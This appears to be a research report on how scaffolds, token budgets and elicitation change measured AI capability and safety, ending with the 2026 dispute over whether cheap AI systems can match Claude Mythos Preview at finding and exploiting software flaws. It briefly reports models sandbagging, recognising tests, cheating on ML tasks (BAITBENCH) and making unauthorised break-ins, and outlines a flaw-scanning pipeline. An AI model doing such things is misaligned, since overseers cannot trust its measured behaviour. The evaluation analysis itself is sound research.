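At a fixed budget, a cheaper scaffold can increase hazard as much as a more accurate one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack in either of two scaffolds, and an attacker can afford one attempt in the expensive scaffold or 40 in the cheap one. If the attempts are independent and failures go unpunished, the chance of at least one success is 5% with the expensive scaffold and about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) with the cheap one, a difference that would not show up in a comparison of success rates per attempt.

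Gundlach and colleagues analysed price and performance together in leaderboard results for 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one cut the price of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. At a given price, scaffolds also explained more of the variation in performance than models did. But many of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark and may be overfitted to it, and the study used only one general-purpose scaffold as its baseline.

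### Models released since the summer of 2026

The gaps between scaffolds look much smaller in the newest comparison. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a large benchmark of software tasks and ran three recent open-weight models on all 642 of them in three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The difference between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs. Token use still differed between scaffolds, and Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in Pi as in mini-SWE-agent.

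New models may still be sensitive to their scaffolds. K3 solved at least 96% of the tasks in every scaffold, so there was little room for a difference. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32. The choice of scaffolds also matters. Kimi K2.7's software repair scores were also fairly close in Pi and OpenCode, but it failed badly in Codex and DeepAgents, which Dan and colleagues did not include. For each of the leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, they report scores on the repaired benchmark in only one scaffold.

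### Scaffolds and measured safety

A scaffold might also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions and appropriate refusal, and scored about 60,000 answers. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in a ReAct loop, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer. Both differences from direct questioning fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts and sends each to the model in a separate call, lowered the figure to 68.6%.

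Much of that drop probably comes from the test rather than the models. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them into parts usually left out the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open form, and the change in format shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. With the format held constant, a scaffold that sent the full question to several copies of the model made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. On open questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. An AI judge scored the open answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so part of the format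 effect may come from the scoring.

The averages also hide opposite movements. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

These tests mostly concern what a model says, and their ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a text search within the prompt and a scratchpad. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to the behaviour of working agents by measuring how often they cheat on machine-learning tasks that contain a tempting shortcut. Switching from their usual scaffolds to OpenCode raised GPT-5.4's cheating rate from 50.9% to 58.0% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant.

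OpenAI's hundredfold drop in unauthorised break-ins may not contradict this, because OpenAI had changed the model's instructions as well as its scaffold. Plausibly, a scaffold that only organises the work leaves a model's tendencies roughly unchanged, while instructions and permissions can change its behaviour a great deal. Nobody has tested the two kinds of change separately on the same dangerous behaviour.

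### Are scaffolds cheap and powerful?

The capability view assumes that tools and scaffolds are cheap to add, and the evidence for this is good. Competent scaffolds are free to download, and Hu and colleagues came close to a commercial product by adding a handful of components to one. Secrecy also offers limited protection. Gundlach and colleagues note that the scaffolding behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March.

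Scaffolds may not stay cheap. Gundlach and colleagues expect companies to spend more on optimising them and to train models inside their own scaffolds, which outsiders could not easily copy. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models already work best in their developers' own agent systems. If that trend continues, someone who stole a model's weights would also need its scaffold to get its full performance.

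The largest gain usually comes from giving a model its first tool. A simple loop with a command line lets a model take actions it could otherwise only describe, and an assessment that leaves this out can miss most of the hazard. After that, better scaffolds have usually added less than 10 points in coding comparisons where the baseline was already competent. Gaps of 30 points or more mostly occur because some scaffolds suit some models badly, and an attacker can close such a gap by trying another free scaffold.

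The capability view therefore requires less of testers in practice than its rhetoric suggests. They need to try several ordinary scaffolds, including the developer's own, and keep the best result, but they don't need to build the most ingenious scaffold imaginable. The evidence doesn't support adding a standard allowance for scaffolding to every score. It also doesn't establish that scaffolds will keep improving, since Gundlach and colleagues had too little data over time to measure a trend.

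All of this also depends on ordinary benchmarks being a fair guide to dangerous tasks. The 50 tasks that Vats and Golev used included six on security, which they ran with two models, for twelve attempts per scaffold. Each scaffold had one or two successes (8% to 17%), far too few to show how much a scaffold helps a model find software flaws.

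## Whether tests can find the upper limit of a model's capability

If a model breaks into a simulated network even once, that shows it can break into networks of that kind, unless it had seen the answer in training or exploited a fault in the grading. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have chosen a poor prompt or an unsuitable scaffold, made too few attempts or stopped too early. Even many failures therefore do not fully rule out the ability.

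People who want to assess underlying capability therefore need evidence that a test came close to the model's limit. How much a failure reveals depends on the quality of the elicitation. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and q the probability that the testers would bring it out if it were there. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

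p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p, the probability before testing that a model has a capability, is 50%. Let q be the probability that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. If the elicitation is thorough and q is 90%, a failure lowers the 50% to 9%. If q is 30%, a failure lowers it only to 41%. Evaluators can't determine q from the score alone.

The effect of the number of attempts is the easiest part of q to calculate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail 34% of the time. The version of the model matters too. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, also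 in 3 of 10 attempts, but only after AISI received a newer version than the one it had tested before release.

Models may also underperform deliberately or recognise that they are in a test, which makes a failure weaker evidence still.

### A checklist for elicitation

The AI Security Institute wrote its elicitation protocol because methods varied between its teams and often transferred badly to other models or tasks. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against test answers leaking into the material they use to develop their methods. During the experiment, they look for and fix gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. Afterwards, they report the results in a common format, including the methods that didn't work.

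The record of failed methods is especially useful for judging q. If a team tried twenty prompts and four scaffolds, and the last dozen changes added nothing, readers have some reason to believe the easy gains are gone. But the checklist can't guarantee that they are. Kimi K2.7's very low scores in two scaffolds came from runs that mostly looked normal, so a search for obvious failures might have missed the problem. The institute itself calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats the more creative parts of its guidance as norms that will change.

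### What more test-time compute adds

Even a careful team has to stop each run at some limit, usually a fixed number of tokens or steps. Until late 2025, the choice of limit made little difference to the results of hacking tests, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Raising the limit mostly made the tests more expensive.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models made productive use of inference budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests AI models for hacking ability, each ran some of their private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's scaffold condensed the earlier history to make such long runs possible. Each doubling of the tokens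 raised the average success rate on AISI's tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points.

AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other fields. The researchers tested each model at a range of token budgets, from low to high, and recorded the overall success rate, the reliability, the tokens used and the hardest tasks the model could reach. An agent can spend a large budget on one long attempt, which gives it room to explore and correct mistakes, or on several shorter attempts, any of which might succeed.

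| Type of task | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (AISI's own tasks) | Up to 50 million tokens | Models solved about 8% of tasks only with 10 million tokens or more |
| Software (Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro) | From 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | From 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
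| Health questions (HealthBench) | Beyond the usual budget | Every model had already levelled off |

The latest models did even better on the hacking tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. That would explain the levelling off on health questions. Planning a biological attack may resemble those questions more than it resembles hacking, because much of the feedback comes from a laboratory. But a flat curve shows that more tokens don't help in that set-up, and a different prompt or some fine-tuning still might.

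Software tasks also vary in how much they benefit from more tokens. METR's results barely changed when it quadrupled Claude Code's token allowance, and AISI cites other METR results as a sign that the gains may not continue on every kind of software work.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

AISI and METR both summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, measured in skilled human working time, for a success rate of 50% or some other figure. To estimate it, testers work out how long each task takes a skilled person, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve. A simple version is

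P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the horizon at 50% success and β describes how quickly the model's success falls off on longer tasks. Setting P to 80% gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon, so nobody should compare the two directly. AISI uses 80% for the hacking figures here. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.

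AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly as t^k, where t is the time the task takes a person and k is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks that show how far a model's horizon extends.

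Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Suppose a rule requires stronger protection for any model with a horizon of at least 8 hours on hacking tasks, but doesn't specify a token budget. Under this rule, one laboratory could test a model with 2.5 million tokens, record 2 hours and clear it, while another could test the same weights with 50 million tokens, record 14 hours and require the protection.

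The budget at which the model crosses the threshold can be estimated by assuming that the horizon grows as a power of the budget. The budget rose 20-fold and the horizon 7-fold, so the exponent is ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65, and the model reaches 8 hours at

2.5 million × (8/2)^(1/0.65) ≈ 21 million tokens.

In the study with Irregular, AISI paid an average of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Very few attackers would find these costs a serious obstacle. A developer that tested with only 2.5 million tokens would have to act once it measured a time horizon of a little over an hour (8/7 hours) to allow for the larger budget alone.

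The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. In AISI's earlier account of these tasks, the longest took 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the tasks tested. AISI had also written that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate horizons. The 2-hour estimate isn't a firm limit at the lower budget either, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time under the cap.

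AISI also concludes that newer models gain more from extra computation. With a larger computation budget, one recent model's horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, compared with a sevenfold increase at the frontier. The gap between them widened greatly in hours, but in proportion it grew only from a factor of 3 to 3.5. The trend across models is stronger evidence. Among models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster with release date at the larger budget than at the smaller one. If the same correction applied to AISI's earlier small-budget estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the task set.

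### When models outgrow the tasks

A test cannot locate a limit that lies above its hardest task. METR had this problem by spring 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. When a model fails few tasks, the estimate of its limit depends more on the choice of statistical method. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

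METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance is becoming less useful as the top of the scale.

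Harder tasks don't remove the uncertainty about human working times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's human times were wrong by as much as people's working times typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 8 hours could then mean anything from 3.5 to 18 hours, which matters little when forecasting the trend but a great deal when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

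The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that progress from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety margin set as a multiple of the horizon therefore gives more protection at some horizon lengths than at others.

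Results on tasks that require judgement are even harder to interpret. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These low scores may show a real limit, but testers would struggle to find out, because without an automatic check they can't easily try thousands of variations and keep the best.

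Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. A 27-hour horizon would have suggested a much higher share. METR (2026) also reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. An assessor therefore can't treat a horizon from one kind of work as the upper limit for another. A low success rate in messy office work gives little reassurance about attacks on software, where an agent can see at once whether an exploit worked.

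### What outside evaluators can test

Outside evaluators often can't run the tests that AISI recommends. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits.

Suppose an evaluator wants to run 100 hacking tasks ten times each, using 50 million tokens per run, or 50 billion in total. At AISI's average price this would cost about $10,000, which many organisations could afford. But if the connection allows a million tokens a minute, the test would take about 35 days. An evaluator with one week has to reduce the token budget, the number of attempts or the number of tasks, and each of these reductions lowers q.

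Evaluators who have access only to the finished product may also underestimate what the model can do. If they can't switch off the safeguards, they may mistake a refusal for an inability, and if they can't fine-tune the model, they can't test what somebody with stolen weights could do. Developers have reasons to limit access, since outsiders could leak trade secrets and supporting them takes staff time, but technical controls and contracts can reduce these problems.

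Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily let the public check their conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations.

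Academic researchers can publish everything, but they often test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. The strongest model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of the test on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. This gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

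The size of the gap depends heavily on the test dates, which Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate for most papers because the papers don't state them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the lag, or researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use a current model.

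Missing details about the set-up add to the problem. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off, yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. To show how small handicaps can combine, Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine independent settings each preserved 90% of a model's ability, only 39% would remain. In practice the settings interact, so this is not an estimate of the real loss.

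The audit covers applied academic research and doesn't measure how far safety tests by AISI or the developers lag. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so they don't know how many negative findings would change. Still, a policymaker who reads that "AI cannot" do something should first check which model the researchers tested, and when.

### Curves, forecasts and lower bounds

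AISI's main remedy is to report a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. This suits an assessment based on specific attackers, because the assessor can read off the model's performance at each attacker's budget. The curve also shows whether the test stopped too soon. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound. If it has stayed flat over a tenfold increase in budget, more tokens probably won't help in that scaffold. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when larger budgets stop letting a model reach harder tasks.

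The scaffold can also cause a curve to flatten. Without the tool that condensed their history, AISI's agents might have run out of context long before 50 million tokens, and the curve would have levelled off however well the model could reason. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure should fall at first, as longer runs produce more successes, and then rise once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget at which it is lowest is a good guide to what a criminal gang that attacks many companies would spend. That budget doesn't show the limit of the model's ability, and an attacker who needs to succeed only once may be willing to spend much more.

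High-budget tests are expensive, so AISI is also working on ways to forecast their results from cheaper runs. If every doubling of the budget adds the same k points to the success rate S, then

S(B) = S(B₀) + k × log₂(B/B₀).

AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so k, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. A tester who measured success rates of 5% at 2 million tokens and 10.4% at 4 million would correctly predict 30% at 50 million. But if each measurement had an independent random error of 2 points, the forecast would have an error of about 12 points. The formula must eventually fail because no success rate can exceed 100%, and it would have been wrong for HealthBench from the start. At present, such forecasts are better for deciding which models need an expensive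 test than for deciding which models can skip one.

The simplest response is to treat every result as a lower bound, as Davidson and colleagues recommended in 2023. This is always logically safe, but a lower bound can show only that a model has reached a threshold. To conclude that a model is below one, an assessor must also assume something about how far its true limit lies above the result, based on either a safety margin or evidence that further elicitation no longer improves results.

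A threshold should therefore include both a score and a budget, such as an 80% horizon of 8 hours with 50 million tokens per attempt. Tests can show that a model falls short of that threshold, even though nobody can establish its limit under every possible set-up. The budget would have to rise as tokens get cheaper.

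## Whether a good system can stand in for a strong model: the 2026 dispute over finding software flaws

A threshold defined by a score and a budget applies to one model at a time. It gives little protection if people can get the same results by building a better system around a weaker model that passes the test. In the spring of 2026, security researchers argued about whether this is possible, after Anthropic held back a model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

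### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The access came with up to $100 million in credits, so that these organisations could fix their programs before such models became common.

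Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this work, and that the skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the case supports the capability view, because a dangerous ability came with general reasoning ability and needed no special system.

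Their scaffold was simple. They ran the model in Claude Code, on a machine cut off from the internet, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. To spread the work out, they first had the model rate each file of a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then started on the highest-rated files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

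Carlini and colleagues had used the same scaffold with earlier models, so most of the improvement should come from the model. The improvement was largest for exploits, which are programs or inputs that turn a flaw into an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

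Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, and only Anthropic knows what it trained the model on. Anthropic also sells models, so it benefits when people believe its newest one is unusually powerful.

### AISLE's reply

Within two days, the security company AISLE published a rebuttal by its founder, Fort. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that the advantage in this field comes from the system, not the model. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, so it has as clear an interest in this conclusion as Anthropic has in the opposite one.

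Fort divides the work into stages:

- scanning a large body of code for the functions worth examining
- detecting what is wrong with a given function
- triage, which means rejecting false alarms and judging how serious the real flaws are
- writing a correct repair
- building an exploit, if somebody wants one

Fort argues that these stages need very different amounts of intelligence, and that low cost, speed and the security expertise built into the scaffold can matter as much as the model. Many adequate models searching everywhere might find more flaws than a single brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

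To test the detection stage, AISLE took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the functions containing them, and gave these functions, with some context, to eight cheap models. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the easier flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, fully recovered the harder flaw, in OpenBSD. Another model classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

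A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers had corrected the function. AISLE checked this with more models. The six that it ran three times on each version reported a flaw in the faulty code in 18 of 18 runs, and in the corrected code in 12 of 18. An alarm from such a model is weak evidence. It multiplies the odds that a function is faulty by

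(18/18) / (12/18) = 1.5,

so if one function in 1,000 has a flaw, about one in 670 of the functions that set off an alarm has one. Corrected code is an unusually hard test, because it looks so much like the faulty version, and the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes in either direction. Fort takes the false alarms as proof that the surrounding system is essential.

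Fort acknowledges that the models didn't have to search for the function, that some prompts hinted at what to consider, and that nobody tried to build an exploit. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) was less careful. It summed up an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model by calling the model "just as good", given more scaffolding.

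### Taking the hints away

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, repeated the test with the whole file as well as with the function isolated. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs per flaw for each of five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When the models had the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 runs, and never with a fully correct explanation. When they had only the function, the three closed models identified the easier flaw in all 24 runs. The harder flaw has three parts that matter only in combination. With the function isolated, the five models named all three parts in 4 of 40 runs, and in one of those the model then called the code safe.

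Finding the right place was therefore a large part of the problem, and AISLE had done it for the models in advance. But Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show that Mythos would have done better with the same prompt. Anthropic also spent far more, finding the OpenBSD flaw in the course of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000. A model that fails eight times out of eight could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a 1% rate would almost guarantee a success in a thousand runs, though someone would then have to pick out any correct report from the thousand.

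AISLE answered the complaint about hints by building a scanner that needs none. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a program of about 1,700 lines that sends every file in a codebase through three steps. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does. A second request then has a model search the file for flaws, using examples of common types. Finally, several rounds of sceptical review try to reject each finding, using text searches of the rest of the code. The program never runs any code or decides where to look next.

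The scanner uses GPT-5.4-nano by default, then OpenAI's smallest model, which could not reliably format its answers. AISLE ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of possible bugs passed the automatic review. The team examined the best 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. In total, this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in model fees.

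Semgrep and AISLE both tested GPT-5.4, so their results allow a rough comparison of the same model in different systems. Searching the whole file, GPT-5.4 found the easier flaw in 2 of 8 runs in Semgrep's test and in 3 of 3 inside AISLE's scanner. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the two companies graded the answers differently, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

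The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort does not report that the scanner rediscovered the harder OpenBSD flaw.

### Who did the reasoning?

A scaffold that narrows the search does work that a stronger model might have done itself. The table shows who or what did that work in three of the set-ups.

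| Stage | AISLE's first test | AISLE's scanner | Anthropic's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the code | AISLE's staff, who knew where the flaw was | Nobody, since the program reads every file | Mythos Preview, which rates the files |
| Recognising the flaw | A cheap model, sometimes with a hint | A cheap model, with examples that AISLE's experts chose | Mythos Preview |
| Rejecting false alarms | Nobody | A cheap model, then people with coding assistants | Mythos Preview, then professional reviewers |
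| Building an exploit | Nobody (some models sketched one in words) | Nobody | Mythos Preview |

In the first test, people did the hardest part of the search, choosing the right file, and they could do so only because Anthropic had already published the answer. That part turned out to be cheap to automate. If reading every file costs less than $100, nobody needs to judge which one to read. *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models*, by Vidoc Security, another security vendor, provides similar evidence. Vidoc used a standard procedure to split its reviews into chunks, and reports reproducing, or at least making progress on, several of the showcased flaws. However, it used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were not weak models.

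AISLE's staff also had to write their knowledge of common flaws into the prompts only once, and they then gave the program away, so later users get that knowledge for free. An attacker with little skill can therefore use the reasoning built into a scaffold as well as a model's. But the prompts cover only the types of flaw the experts had in mind, mostly memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs. A stronger model needs less of this help and can find types of flaw that nobody thought to list.

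Triage has proved harder to automate with weak models. Even AISLE's scan needed people and coding assistants for the last step, and the assistants presumably ran on stronger models than the scanner did. The $100 excludes this step, so it isn't the full cost of finding and confirming a flaw.

### Can more attempts replace a better model?

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) raises the possibility that security will become a contest over who uses more tokens. The title refers to the puzzles computers solve to add entries to the Bitcoin ledger, where the only method is repeated guessing. The programmer antirez objects that enough guesses will always solve these puzzles, but a model may be unable to understand a particular flaw however often it tries.

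If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw in each attempt, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding it, so the side that can pay for more attempts will usually succeed. More attempts make no difference if the chance is zero, and antirez believes the model's intelligence determines which flaws it has no chance of finding.

The main example is the harder OpenBSD flaw, which antirez tried on weak models. antirez found that they sometimes mentioned its parts but did not understand why the combination was dangerous. That description fits the run in which Semgrep's model named all three parts and then called the code safe. It is harder to square with GPT-OSS-120b's success in AISLE's test, although AISLE had isolated the function and given the model a hint. The disagreement will be hard to settle by experiment, because showing that a model's chance of success per attempt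 is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row.

An attacker may not need to find the subtle flaws. XBOW (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, notes that an attacker needs only one way in, whereas a defender has to find as many as possible. If a program contains ten simple flaws and one subtle one, a cheap scanner that can never find the subtle one is still enough for the attacker. The scanner's inability to find subtle flaws matters most for well-tested software, where people have already removed the simple ones.

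### The same system with different models

While AISLE changed the system and kept the models cheap, XBOW tested different models in its own agents, which attack copies of web applications with known flaws. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. A flaw counted as found only if the agent proved it was exploitable. A better model therefore helped a great deal in a system that already worked well.

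But the system around the model still mattered. Removing access to the running website hurt results more than removing the source code, even though every flaw in the benchmark could be found from the code alone. XBOW sells access to running websites. On one narrow task, judging whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1% with prompts that XBOW had tuned for it, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. Ziegler also found that Mythos Preview was not the best value at a given running cost, and that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer was often the better choice.

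The evidence that a good system cannot stand in for a strong model is strongest for exploits. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model also received the developers' fix, so it did not have to find the flaw. A program graded how far the model got through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Every model used the same plain scaffold and had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw. Lee and Brumley then repeated the test with prompts that urged a model on when it was stuck or stopped early. They also tried OpenAI's Codex, but only with GPT-5.5.

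| Model and set-up | Flaws with limited control | Flaws with full control | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, plain | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 37 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 8 | 0 | $20 |

With Codex, GPT-5.5 achieved one full success, on a flaw where it had already come within a step of the top of the ladder using the plain scaffold. Lee and Brumley call the gain from the scaffold "real but small". By comparison, changing the model made a difference of 18 flaws. The scaffolds made a real difference lower on the ladder, where coaching raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 flaws to 22 but halved Gemini's, partly because failed connections ended more of its runs early.

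Lee and Brumley think the models were limited by their reasoning rather than the budget, because most unsuccessful runs ended before using up their turns. If so, more money would probably not have let GPT-5.5 catch up with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's 123 runs in Codex cost about $1,230 and produced one full success, while Mythos Preview's 123 plain runs cost about $25,000 and produced 18, or about $1,400 each. The cost per success was similar, but GPT-5.5's figure is close to meaningless because it is based on a single success.

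But Codex is a general coding product. A fair test of AISLE's thesis would give GPT-5.5 a scaffold that experts had designed for building exploits, and nobody did that here. The study was also not wholly independent. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a security company. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic ran the Claude models and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley for checking. By then the benchmark's leaderboard listed another model with full control of 2 flaws, again only in a proprietary scaffold.

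A second benchmark, ExploitGym, supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 15. Both ran in Claude Code with the same prompts and a two-hour limit, so the tenfold difference comes from the model.

### What later evidence adds

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks in June and assessed finding and exploiting flaws separately. At exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Earlier reports had found the two models equal because some testers used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview and several benchmarks were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

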